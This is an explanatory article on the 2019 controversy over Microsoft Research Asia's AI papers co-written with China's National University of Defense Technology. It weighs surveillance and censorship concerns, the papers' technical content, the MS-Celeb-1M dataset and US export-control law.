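# Microsoft Research Asia's AI Papers with China's National University of Defense Technology and the 2019 Controversy

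## What was reported in April 2019, and how senators and Microsoft responded

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that researchers at Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, had written three papers on artificial intelligence with researchers from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which the Chinese military runs. Experts told the newspaper that the methods could be used for surveillance and censorship. Two Republican senators, Marco Rubio of Florida and Ted Cruz of Texas, criticised Microsoft, and Rubio accused it of complicity in human rights abuses. Microsoft answered that its researchers did lawful, fundamental research and published it openly. The company did not dispute the papers' existence or authorship. The disagreement was over how the papers could be used, and whether the collaboration gave the Chinese military anything it could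 not have learned by reading them.

### The laboratory and the university

Microsoft announced the laboratory, its first research facility in Asia, on 4 November 1998 under the name Microsoft Research, China. According to Microsoft (1998), the company planned to spend about $80 million on it over six years. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist known for his work on speech recognition, headed the laboratory. Its staff of five was to grow to 100 within a few years, working on speech, vision, graphics and natural language.

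Microsoft planned from the start for the laboratory to have close ties with the Chinese state. Government officials attended the announcement, and Microsoft promised to work with the government, local universities and research institutes to help China develop "a strong IT industry". China's minister of information industry, Wu Jichuan, welcomed the laboratory partly because it would help train scientific talent. Both sides presented this cooperation as a benefit in 1998, but twenty years later American critics faulted Microsoft for much the same thing.

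The laboratory has since expanded beyond Beijing, with staff in Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong, according to Microsoft Research Asia's *About us*, which describes its work as both basic and applied research. Its standing in Chinese AI rests heavily on its former researchers. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats invite Microsoft to advise Congress on CCP AI race*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that thousands of researchers who trained there went on to major Chinese AI companies, including several at DeepSeek. Some people call the laboratory the "cradle of Chinese AI". The Dispatch's *Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create* is more critical, pointing out that former laboratory staff at Tencent built WeChat, China's leading messaging app, which it calls a tool of mass surveillance. What former employees build elsewhere is weak evidence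 about any particular paper, but it helps explain why a handful of the laboratory's papers could become national news in the United States.

NUDT is in Changsha, in southern China. It grew out of a military engineering academy that opened in Harbin in 1953, and now has about 2,000 teaching staff and 15,000 students. A general heads the university, which answers to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Picking flowers, making honey*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, Joske (2018) described NUDT as the Chinese military's largest science and technology university. It was also the main source of military scientists China sent to study abroad. By 2013 it had reportedly sent more than 1,600 people overseas as students or visiting scholars, including roughly a third of its PhD scholars.

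NUDT is best known for its supercomputers, including Tianhe-1A, which once ranked as the fastest in the world. In February 2015 the US government put NUDT on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports of controlled items need a licence. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and its successor, Tianhe-2, and officials believed that both machines were involved in "nuclear explosive activities". When the three papers came out in 2018, the US government had already publicly treated NUDT as a security concern for three years.

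### The Financial Times report

The story appeared on Wednesday 10 April 2019, and newspapers elsewhere reprinted it. *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*, the version in The Irish Times, reported that Microsoft had been working with a military-run Chinese university on AI research "that could be used for surveillance and censorship". It based this on three papers, published between March and November 2018, that academics at MSRA had written with researchers affiliated with NUDT.

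One of the papers described how to recover an environment map, an image that records the amount and colour of light reaching a point from every direction, from a picture of a human face. The newspaper also mentioned two or more other papers with NUDT co-authors, but named only one of their subjects, machine reading (getting a computer to understand written text).

Most of the alarm in the Financial Times story came from outside experts. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, said the papers raised "red flags" because of the nature of the technology, the authors' affiliations, and what people already knew about how China was using such technology. Others described how an intelligence agency or a censor might use the methods. The newspaper did not report that any Chinese agency had used the research, or that the military had commissioned it.

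According to the story, the papers were also part of a longer relationship, in which Microsoft Research ran several "tech clubs" for students at Chinese universities with known military links, including NUDT, Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. Unlike NUDT, Beihang and Harbin are run by civilians, but they do a very large amount of military work. Both belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Joske (2019) found in *China Defence Universities Tracker* that Harbin spent 52% of its research budget on defence in 2018, and Beihang roughly 60%. More than 10,000 Seven Sons graduates join the defence research sector every year, just under 30% of those who find jobs.

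A company that runs a student club at such a university can therefore expect some of the members to end up working on weapons. How much that matters depends on what the clubs did, and the Financial Times did not report what students learned there, how many belonged, or what Microsoft paid for. The clubs make it harder to regard the three papers as a chance collaboration between a few researchers, but they don't show that anything of military value was transferred.

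Other outlets then shortened the story, and in several cases changed it. Ma's Business Insider article, *Microsoft accused of being 'complicit' in persecution of 1 million Muslims*, summed up the three papers as being about "AI and facial analysis", although the body of the article attributes work on faces to only one of them. Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance raises ethics concerns for China-U.S. AI industry sharing* made the same mistake. TechNode's *Senior Republicans criticise Microsoft's China work* referred to Microsoft's involvement in building surveillance systems for the Chinese government and to a possible breach of US law, neither of which the Financial Times had alleged. A Daily Caller News Foundation commentary said the technology would be able to pick out slight ethnic differences.

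AFP, in a report carried by the Hong Kong Free Press, correctly listed face analysis and machine reading as separate topics, as did Coda Story. The error matters because three papers on faces would look like a research programme in facial recognition, the technology most closely tied to the repression in Xinjiang. One paper that uses faces to work out lighting and another about answering questions from text look much less like such a programme.

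### What the senators alleged

No senator appears in the text that The Irish Times published. Rubio and Cruz commented to the Financial Times after the story came out. Rubio's accusation was much more serious than Cruz's, though people often quote the two together as if they had made the same accusation.

In a statement that Ma printed in full, Rubio said it was "deeply disturbing that an American company would be actively working with the Chinese military". He said the work served "to further build up the government's surveillance network against its own people" and called it "an act that makes them complicit" in aiding China's "totalitarian censorship apparatus and egregious human rights abuses".

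Rubio made several claims at once, and the Financial Times's evidence supports some better than others. On the facts it reported, Microsoft employees had worked with people from a military institution. But the newspaper had not shown that this work built up China's surveillance network; its experts had said that the methods could be used that way. Rubio treated this possible use as an actual one, and his accusation of complicity depends on it, since a company can hardly be complicit in surveillance to which it contributed nothing. Complicity would presumably also depend on what Microsoft knew or should have known about its partners, which Rubio did not address.

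Cruz spoke mostly of risk. "We must ensure that American business interests are not enabling the ..." he said, in remarks that the Washington Examiner later reprinted. He added that doing business in China "carries significant and deepening risk". These remarks warn companies in general to be vigilant, and the warning could hold even if the three papers were harmless. He went further that day when he said American companies should "rethink their role in aiding China", which assumes that they have one. He did not say that Microsoft had knowingly helped the Chinese military, or that these papers had harmed anyone.

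### Microsoft's reply

A Microsoft spokeswoman sent Business Insider a two-sentence statement, and AFP received nearly the same words by email on the Thursday. Microsoft said its researchers, often academics themselves, do "fundamental research" with prominent specialists in many countries. It said this research is guided by its principles, which it did not name, and "fully complies with US and local laws". It added that it publishes the research "to ensure transparency so that everyone can benefit from our work".

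In US law, "fundamental research" means research intended for open publication, which export rules largely leave uncontrolled. Microsoft's description of the work as fundamental and open therefore supports the rest of its reply, since such work was probably lawful. Microsoft did not mention NUDT, the military or Xinjiang. It also did not say whether anyone at the company had considered the co-authors' employer before the work began, which a reader worried by Rubio's statement would most want to know.

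The two sides largely addressed different questions. Rubio objected to the consequences of the research, and a paper can be legal and public and still be useful to a police state. Microsoft defended how its researchers had worked. That answer, though incomplete, was sufficient only if the papers had little to offer a surveillance agency or if a military co-author gained nothing that a reader would not.

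### Why the story landed when it did

The three papers had been public for five to thirteen months before they drew controversy. But by the spring of 2019, American politicians and journalists were paying close attention to technology and repression in Xinjiang, the northwestern Chinese region where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. A UN panel of experts estimated that China was holding about a million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in camps there. The Chinese government defended its security measures there as counter-terrorism. For months, Rubio and members of Congress from both parties had been pressing the Trump administration to impose sanctions and to act on the use of American technology in Xinjiang.

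Some American companies had already come under pressure. In February 2019 the biotechnology firm Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling China the kind of equipment used to build a DNA database of Uyghurs. That month a security researcher exposed a database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company. According to AFP, it held personal information on 2.6 million people in Xinjiang and tracked their locations. SenseNets listed Microsoft as a partner at the time. Microsoft declined to comment on this to AFP, while Biometric Update reported that Microsoft had denied working with SenseNets on surveillance. The leak was unrelated to the three papers, but it had brought Microsoft's name into coverage of tracking in Xinjiang two months earlier.

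Universities were also reconsidering their Chinese partners. The week before the story ran, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cut ties with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and introduced a special review for "elevated risk" collaborations, including those with China. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told the Financial Times that academic partnerships with China were "increasingly under the microscope". He said the FBI was worried about espionage and the Defense Department about frontier technologies reaching the PLA.

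The US government was also reviewing its export controls. On 19 November 2018 the Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which asked the public how the government should identify new technologies essential to national security. The Financial Times wrote in April 2019 that the department was "currently seeking" comments, but the deadline had been 19 December 2018, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). Officials were still debating whether tighter controls should cover research collaborations. Sacks said the papers sat "at the centre of a perfect storm".

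The anger seems to have led to little formal action. No letter from either senator to Microsoft about the papers has surfaced, nor has any hearing or official inquiry into them. The closest was a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 5 June 2019, held for the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Cruz used it to question witnesses about American technology's role in Chinese repression and to promote his bill against Chinese espionage at American universities, according to *We Must Begin to Rethink the Assumptions That Have Guided U.S. Policies* (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, 2019). The opening remarks in the hearing transcript (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2019) deal with repression in China as a whole, including the mass internment in Xinjiang.

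In later years, senators questioned Microsoft about China more broadly. At a hearing on AI in September 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether the company was "too entwined" with the country, according to The News International's *US legislators stress as Microsoft forms smooth AI ties with 'rival' China*. The Senate Commerce Committee, by then chaired by Cruz, later invited Smith to discuss how the United States could beat China in AI. A Senate aide told the Washington Examiner that the committee's Democrats had chosen him as a witness.

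## What the papers do, and whether that is surveillance technology

When Rubio made his accusation of complicity, he assumed that the papers could help China watch its people. Helena Legarda, a researcher at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, said that the new methods might be contributing to the crackdown in Xinjiang and that many of the technologies were "dual-use", according to AFP's *Microsoft's work with Chinese military university raises eyebrows* (2019).

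"Dual-use" is an accurate term for the papers, but it does little to show whether they are surveillance technology. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of EU law, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. People often stretch the term to cover repressive uses. Most of computer science would qualify, so it is more useful to ask how much work it would take to turn a paper into a working surveillance system.

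Engineers design some technology specifically for surveillance. EU export rules, as quoted by the export-control trade publication WorldECR (2024), define this as items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". Other technology has a different main purpose, but an agency could readily adapt it for surveillance. For example, deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic, has many legitimate uses in cybersecurity, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, but some surveillance tools also depend on it. Research that adds to general knowledge, such as a better way to train neural networks, has the loosest connection. Surveillance draws on it, as do many other applications.

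### Identifying the papers

The text in The Irish Times gives no titles, but it quotes one paper as offering a better understanding of surroundings "not viewed by the camera", with a "variety of vision applications". Both phrases come from the conclusion of *Faces as Lighting Probes via Unsupervised Deep Highlight Extraction* (Yi, Zhu et al., 2018). Adam Harvey, a researcher whose investigation supplied data for the Financial Times story, also names this paper in *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021). Without the newspaper's confirmation, the identification is about as certain as it can be.

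The other two papers are harder to identify. The best candidates are both on machine reading comprehension, the task of answering a question from a given passage of text. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) reports a result dated 28 August 2018. *Attention-Guided Answer Distillation for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2018) compares its system with others as of 9 May. Both papers have authors from MSRA and NUDT, and both fit the newspaper's range of March to November.

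But they aren't the only candidates. *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), a survey of the field, cites another 2018 paper, on a system called the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, whose authors include several of the same people from both institutions. The newspaper named only one other subject, machine reading, so one of its three papers could be about something else.

### How a face reveals the lighting around it

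Graphics specialists often record the lighting in a place by photographing a mirrored ball. Each bright spot on the ball reflects a light, and the ball's shape shows which direction the light came from. Yi and colleagues observed that a face works somewhat like a bad mirrored ball, because oily skin produces fairly sharp highlights and the surface of a face points in many directions. Their method turns an ordinary photograph of a face into an environment map of the light around it.

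The first step is to separate the highlights from the rest of the picture, because light that reflects straight off the skin's oily surface carries information about its source, while light that scatters more diffusely mostly reveals the skin's colour and shading. Yi and colleagues trained a neural network to do this, starting with computer-generated faces for which they knew the correct separation. They made 50 face shapes, gave each three skin tones, and lit them with 200 real environment maps, half indoor and half outdoor.

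The network then did poorly on real photographs, and nobody had a large collection of real faces with the highlights already separated. So the researchers used a trick. A person's skin has the same pattern of colour in every photograph, whatever the lighting. They took four aligned photographs of the same celebrity from MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of face images, and had the network subtract its estimated highlights from each. They then turned the colours that remained into four rows of numbers, $c_1$ to $c_4$, and stacked them in a matrix:

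$$D = \begin{bmatrix} c_1 \\ c_2 \\ c_3 \\ c_4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sigma_2(D)$$

If the network has removed the highlights perfectly, the four rows match and a single pattern describes the whole matrix, so the second singular value, $\sigma_2$, is zero. If traces of highlight remain, the rows differ and $\sigma_2$ grows. Training the network to make $\sigma_2$ small therefore teaches it to remove highlights without being given the correct answer. This is called the "low-rank loss" because a matrix that a single pattern can describe has a rank of one.

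Next, the method estimates the three-dimensional shape of the face and traces each highlight back towards the light that caused it, as one would with a mirrored ball. The resulting map of the lighting is blurry, because skin spreads each reflection over a range of directions. The method sharpens the map using deconvolution, a standard calculation that reverses a known blur. The amount of blur comes from a database of skin measurements, with separate values for ten regions of the face (the nose and forehead are oilier, for example). A final step corrects the colours of highlights that were too bright for the camera to record accurately.

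The stated purpose was augmented reality. Apps such as Snapchat add virtual hats and sunglasses to selfies, which look fake partly because their lighting doesn't match the scene. Yi and colleagues tested their method on synthetic faces. They lit a computer model of a rabbit with the estimated lighting and compared it with the same rabbit under the true lighting. For a matt rabbit, the average error was more than a third lower than that of an earlier method that also used faces (10.78 against 17.77 outdoors, and 13.18 against 20.52 indoors).

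### What an intelligence agency could learn

Pedro Domingos, a professor of AI at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that an intelligence agency with pictures of "people of interest" could use the technology to learn something about where those people were that they hadn't realised they were revealing. Yi and colleagues included a demonstration close to this scenario.

The researchers took one photograph of three people in a room with two lamps. The method estimated each face's position relative to the camera and made a separate environment map from each face. A lamp appears in a slightly different direction from each face, so the researchers could calculate its position from two faces and check the result with the third. They located one lamp to within 0.41 metres and the other to within 0.51. When they supplied the true positions of the faces, the errors fell to 0.20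 and 0.49 metres.

An agency trying to find the room in this photograph would learn that there were two lamps, roughly where they stood, and the colour of their light. Domingos is right that this is information about the place, and the people in the picture might not expect to reveal it. If the agency already had photographs of several candidate rooms, it might rule out those with the wrong lighting. Outdoors, the sun's height and the time of day could together narrow down the location a little, though ordinary shadows often reveal the sun's height anyway.

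The agency would not learn the address or who the people were, and it would not get a legible picture of the rest of the room. Highlights on skin come mainly from bright sources, and nothing in the results suggests the method could recover a street sign or the face of someone behind the camera. The demonstration also used a single photograph, with two lamps and three usable faces.

Yi and colleagues clearly did not design the method for surveillance. An investigator could use it with little adaptation, but only for this narrow purpose. Its main contribution is to general knowledge about images and light. This fits the account of Yu Zhou, a Vassar College professor who studies China's technology industry, who told AFP that MSRA tends to do long-term research that does not transfer immediately to applications such as monitoring a population.

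Harvey suggests a different use, in 3D face recognition. This is plausible, since changes in lighting make faces harder to match and the network can remove some of their effects. But Yi and colleagues did not test whether it improves face recognition. Some later descriptions overstate what the paper shows. The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* called the subject "new methods of tracking through analysis of human faces", but the method works on a single still image and does not track anyone.

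All of these error figures are from 2018, so they are weak evidence of what an agency could do today. Security companies have begun to add general vision-language models to video-surveillance products, and these models can answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that when the research firm IPVM tested one of these products, some results were impressive and others "incredibly bad". Even so, an agency that wanted to learn about a room from a picture would probably now start with a general model, which can analyze the furniture, the view and the writing on the wall, before it tried to use the highlights on a person's nose.

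### The face dataset

The celebrity photographs came from MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset much more closely connected to surveillance than the lighting method is. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released it from Microsoft Research. It had about 10 million images, which they believed made it the largest public dataset of its kind. They wanted researchers to build systems that could recognise a million celebrities, and suggested uses such as captioning images and analysing news video.

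The images showed nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft had collected the images from the web without asking the people in them, according to a Financial Times report carried by the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. Many were not celebrities in the usual sense. Harvey found 798 journalists, as well as activists and academics, some of whom had publicly criticised surveillance. Users of the dataset included IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba, and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii, both of which supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang.

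Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019, but sources disagree about the month. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) gives June, while Harvey gives April in one place and May in another. BusinessDay places the withdrawal within days of a Financial Times report on which companies were using the data, which it dates to April. June may be when the removal became widely known. Microsoft said that the research challenge was over and that the employee who ran the site had since left. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, suspected that Microsoft's lawyers were worried about European data protection law.

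By then it was too late to recall the data. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version for a face recognition competition in 2019, and copies circulated on file-sharing sites. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites Peng and colleagues' study of withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M and a surveillance dataset from Duke University. Researchers were still using them in hundreds of published papers months after their withdrawal.

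Companies that make facial recognition software could use MS-Celeb-1M almost unchanged, and several did. The dataset is a far better candidate than the lighting paper for the Microsoft research from this period that most directly helped Chinese surveillance companies. Yi and colleagues used it because they needed several photographs of the same person, and that doesn't make their method facial recognition.

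### Machine reading and censorship

Reading systems at the time of *Read + Verify* would produce an answer even when the passage did not contain one. The paper addresses this problem using SQuAD 2.0, a Stanford test that includes 53,775 unanswerable questions. For example, a question might be about the decline of rainforests when the passage says that they spread. In the paper's system, a "reader" picks out the likeliest answer and estimates the chance that the question has none. A "verifier" then compares the sentence containing that answer with the question and estimates the same chance. If the average of the two estimates is high enough, the system gives no answer.

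It scored 74.2 out of 100 on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Humans scored 89.5. The verifier contributed only a little, raising the score from 73.7 to 74.8 on the questions that the researchers used during development.

*Attention-Guided Answer Distillation* presents a way to reduce the computation needed to answer questions about a passage. Researchers often got their best scores by combining many models, which was slow. Hu and colleagues trained one model to imitate a group of 12. It learned from the group's answers and from which words the group connected with each other, and it also learned to be less confident in the most plausible wrong answer. The single model ran 12 times faster than the group, with an F1 score of 88.1 against 88.5. It did slightly better than the group when the passage contained an added misleading sentence.

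Elsa Kania, an expert on Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, told the Financial Times that machine reading could be used for censorship. Chinese officials, she said, "see natural language processing as a way to enable censorship at scale". An automated censor has to collect posts, decide which ones break the rules, and then delete them or pass them to a human. Machine reading could help with the decision by answering a question about every post, such as "Which official does this criticise?" Most posts would criticise nobody, so a system that can detect when a question has no answer would be useful. A system that runs 12 times faster would also be useful, because there would be millions of posts to check.

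A censor would still have to supply most of the system. It would have to write the rules and turn them into questions. The models were trained on English passages, largely from Wikipedia, so they would need retraining on Chinese social media, where people use slang, irony and deliberate misspellings to get past censors. The censor would also need access to the posts and the power to remove them. A censor in 2018 could have taken the more direct approach of training a classifier on posts that human censors had already removed. The classifier would learn to recognise forbidden posts without having to answer questions about them.

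Kania's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about language processing in general than as one about these papers, neither of which is close to being a censorship tool. Later developments also support the general claim. General language models now routinely answer questions about a passage, and a censor can give one a rule in plain words and ask whether a post breaks it, which makes the specialised reading-comprehension models of 2018 obsolete for this purpose.

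### How broadly to define surveillance research

Some scholars would object that this way of sorting the papers understates computer vision's role in surveillance. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people, including data about the spaces where people live and work. They read 100 papers from a leading computer vision conference and 100 patents that cited such papers, and found that 90% involved extracting data about humans, while only 1% dealt solely with things other than humans. Nature published a version of the study in 2025 (Nature Asia press release, 2025).

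The lighting paper would fall under this definition in two ways, since it analyses faces and reveals something about the rooms they are in. Kalluri and colleagues also argue that a paper's stated purpose is a poor guide to its eventual use. Of the papers from the 2010s that patents cited, 79% were cited in at least one surveillance patent. But that figure leaves out papers that no patent cited, and the researchers counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained certain words. A patent can mention security cameras in a long list of possible applications, and citing a paper doesn't prove the invention depends on it.

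*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) used a much narrower definition. It counted papers on six tasks: recognising faces, re-identifying a person across different images, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. Such papers made up about 5.5% of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. It left out research that only enables these tasks, such as aligning images of faces, because that research can also improve things like photo filters. The lighting paper would probably have been left out for the same reason.

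The narrow count is better for judging a single paper, because a label that applies to 90% of a field does little to distinguish the papers in it. But general research does matter to surveillance. One of Acharya and colleagues' own examples, the most cited 2019 paper on re-identifying people, described a system that followed shoppers across six cameras in a supermarket. It suggested that the biggest source of recent progress was better general methods for training neural networks. Anyone who helped develop those methods contributed something to surveillance. If that is enough to make research objectionable, the objection applies to far more than Microsoft's work with NUDT. Kalluri and colleagues found that the United States produced more of the papers cited in surveillance patents than the next several countries combined.

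## Whether open research with a military university helps the military

How much NUDT gained from working with Microsoft, beyond what anyone could learn by reading the papers, depends partly on what the collaboration involved. The papers' title pages and acknowledgements give more information about this than the news coverage did.

### Who wrote the papers and who paid for them

| Paper | Authors from NUDT | Authors from Microsoft | Funding acknowledged |
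|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, on lighting | 2, both also at Simon Fraser University in Canada | 1 | Canadian public research grant; China Scholarship Council award to the first author |
| Hu and colleagues, on answer distillation | 4 | 3 | Chinese state research grant |
| Hu and colleagues, on unanswerable questions | 4 (the same people) | 2 | Chinese state research grant |

The lighting paper looks more like a Canadian project than a Chinese one. Three of its four authors listed Simon Fraser addresses, and two of them also listed NUDT. The fourth, Stephen Lin, worked for Microsoft in Beijing. Canada's science funding council paid for the work, and the China Scholarship Council, a government body that sends students abroad, supported Yi.

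The two reading papers, assuming they are the ones the Financial Times meant, fit the newspaper's description better. Minghao Hu, the first author of both, was at NUDT's College of Computer and did the work as a Microsoft intern. Both papers also build on the team's earlier Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, so this was a continuing partnership. The Chinese grants are less significant, because academics in China routinely receive state funding, which does not show that the military commissioned the work.

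NUDT is part of the PLA, so it is defensible to say that Microsoft was "working with the Chinese military". But the phrase suggests a contract, or officers setting the task, and nothing in the papers points to either. The title pages also don't show whether any of the authors held a military rank. It would be more accurate to say that Microsoft researchers wrote papers with people from a military university, one of whom was an intern in Microsoft's laboratory.

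### The argument for complicity

Rubio did not spell out why the papers made Microsoft complicit. A full argument would need four claims:

1. NUDT serves the PLA.
2. Co-authorship gave NUDT something it would otherwise have lacked.
3. What NUDT gained helps China to fight wars or repress people.
4. Microsoft knew this, or should have known it.

It is hard to dispute that NUDT serves the PLA. According to Joske, Yang Xuejun, the general who ran NUDT from 2011 to 2017, implied that its overseas academic links were a form of "military–civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian science to strengthen its armed forces. One could still object that a group studying reading comprehension is not a weapons group, and that people should judge researchers by their own work. What a group studies does affect how much the military is likely to gain from a particular paper.

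### What a co-author learns that a reader does not

The central claim is that NUDT gained something from co-authorship. Andy Chun, a computer scientist at City University of Hong Kong, gave the main reason to doubt it. He said in an AFP report carried by the Hong Kong Free Press that the authors were "basically sharing with the rest of the world how to replicate their approaches", and that others could then build on the work.

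The reading papers support Chun's view because they gave enough detail for a competent group anywhere to rebuild the system. Hu and colleagues published the settings they used to train their models and linked to a public worksheet. They also reported that training the model in two stages, which had worked for other researchers, made its scores worse.

*Read + Verify* also shows how much researchers can get from publication alone. One of its verifiers adapts GPT, a language model that the American company OpenAI had described earlier that year. OpenAI had no co-author on the paper. Researchers from NUDT were using its work within months, without needing a partnership, because OpenAI had published it. Their Microsoft colleagues may have helped them use it.

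Published papers leave out tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by working together. For example, Yi and colleagues prepared their celebrity photographs partly by hand, removing any in which the person had a strong expression or the lighting had several colours. A reader learns this rule, but someone who worked with the team would also have seen which borderline photographs they removed and whether removing them made much difference. Much of machine learning depends on this kind of knowledge. Researchers have to tell a bad idea from a bug in the code and decide when to give up on an experiment, which they usually learn from more experienced people.

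Hu's internship is therefore a better reason for concern than anything in the papers. ChinAI's *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities* translates an article from the Chinese outlet Qbit AI that calls an internship at the laboratory a "stepping stone to success". People who worked at the laboratory did take their skills elsewhere, including Sun Jian, who later became chief scientist of the facial recognition company Megvii. But Megvii is a private company, and Microsoft could not have prevented such moves by turning away researchers from NUDT.

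NUDT probably gained something from working with Microsoft that a reader of the published papers would not, but the gain looks modest. Very little of what it gained from the lighting paper probably came from Microsoft, since the paper's two NUDT authors were at a Canadian university and only one Microsoft researcher took part. From the reading papers, NUDT gained at least one researcher with experience in a leading laboratory, and perhaps some of what Hu's three NUDT co-authors learned. It already had computing expertise, having built some of the world's fastest computers. Microsoft also gained from the reading papers, since Hu was the first author on both and one described a system that was among the best in the world at its task when the team submitted it.

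### What the PLA does with foreign training

Besides her concern about Xinjiang, Legarda told AFP that dual-use technologies could help the PLA modernise and reach its goal of being a "world-class military" by 2049. The best evidence on what the PLA does with outside training is Joske's 2018 study, which found that the PLA had sponsored more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007. Roughly 500 each went to the United States and Britain, and roughly 300 each to Australia and Canada. About half were PhD scholars, and nearly all were Communist Party members who returned to China on time.

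The PLA's newspaper described the purpose of study abroad as "picking flowers in foreign lands to make honey in China". In 2016, NUDT specialists in graduate education advised students to choose where to study abroad primarily by how relevant the research was to their work in China. A supervisor at NUDT asked a physicist about to leave for Sweden, "Without breakthroughs in physics, how can there be rapid developments in weaponry?"

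This is good evidence of what NUDT wants from foreign training, but weaker evidence that NUDT gets it, because much of the material comes from Chinese military and state publications, whose writers had reason to make the programme sound useful. In one of Joske's more concrete cases, scientists at Australia's national research agency worked on cloud computing with NUDT scientists who were also using it for combat simulations.

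No comparable evidence has surfaced about the researchers who wrote the three papers. The papers' subjects are also further from weapons than the hypersonic missiles and navigation systems that some of Joske's scientists worked on. Research on reading comprehension could plausibly help military intelligence process large amounts of text. The link to repression is more distant, because police and civilian agencies do most of China's domestic surveillance and censorship. Rubio's accusation was mainly about surveillance and censorship, so it is harder to support than a claim that Microsoft helped to train the PLA's researchers.

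Joske's count covers scientists who went abroad, so it would not include an internship in Beijing. He recommended closer scrutiny of visa applications by Chinese military scientists, but that would miss such interns too. Someone from Changsha does not need a visa to work in Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, so only Microsoft was in a position to check.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Zhou doubted that the laboratory's research had immediate uses in surveillance. She also told AFP that AI researchers would find it difficult to avoid China because Chinese scientists had made many advances and were generating the data that the field relies on.

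Jeffrey Ding, a scholar who writes the ChinAI newsletter, made a related argument. He "pushed back strongly" against the reports in 2019 and later recalled two objections in ChinAI. One was that the reports did not link to the papers, which is a fair complaint about the version in The Irish Times. Readers who found the papers would have learned that one was largely Canadian, but they would also have learned about Hu's internship, which makes Microsoft look worse.

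Ding also objected that the reports ignored what the United States gains. In his view, American national security benefits from access to global research networks such as Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and "some degree of leakage is the tradeoff". If he is right, closing the laboratory to stop a few papers would do American security more harm than good.

But Microsoft could have kept most of those benefits without working with NUDT. Zhou's question is about avoiding China, but China has many universities that the army does not run. Joske complained in 2018 that Western universities showed little sign of distinguishing between the Chinese military and their other Chinese partners. Ding also wrote that it was important to scrutinise ties between American technology firms and the Chinese military.

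ASPI, the think tank that published Joske's study, counts at least 68 Chinese universities that are officially part of the defence system or supervised by the agency in charge of defence industry. It also accepts that much research with Chinese partners benefits both sides. A company could reasonably struggle to decide which of those 68 to work with, but NUDT is an easy case because it is a military university, as its name shows.

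Sacks raised the broader question in The Irish Times of how far the Chinese government was exploiting both the openness of academic research and its long history of joint partnerships. Openness and partnerships call for different remedies. Microsoft would lose little by turning down a co-author from NUDT, but to keep NUDT from reading its research, it would have to not publish it. Openness may also have done more harm than partnerships, since Megvii could get Microsoft's face dataset just by downloading it.

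### What American law allowed

Microsoft said that the research complied fully with American law, although NUDT was on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) requires a licence for every item subject to US export rules if NUDT is the buyer, a recipient or the end user, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. The requirement covers transfers within China, so Microsoft would have needed a licence even to hand over such an item in Beijing.

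These terms are broader than those for Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, for which the list requires licences only for more sensitive items, according to the University of Georgia's *Export Control* page. The 2015 rule was lenient in one respect, however, because officials would review applications involving NUDT case by case, whereas they usually refuse those for other listed bodies. In June 2019, two months after the Financial Times story, the bureau added four aliases that NUDT had used. The law firm Winston & Strawn reported that the bureau also named NUDT as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale supercomputers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second.

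The list restricts the transfer of goods, software and technology, but it doesn't forbid people to talk to NUDT or write papers with its staff. US export rules generally exempt published information and the results of fundamental research. A researcher can therefore work out a new way to train a model with someone from NUDT, discuss it for months and publish it without a licence.

These exclusions cover what the research produces, but not everything that goes into it. Hu and colleagues ran their experiments on a single Nvidia Tesla P100, an American processor. An intern could probably use one legally in Microsoft's laboratory, but sending one to NUDT would have required a licence. Microsoft would also have needed a licence to share controlled technology that it meant to keep secret, even if only to help with a paper. Research also stops counting as fundamental if the researchers accept commercial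 or security restrictions on publishing it, although a company may check a draft for trade secrets before publication.

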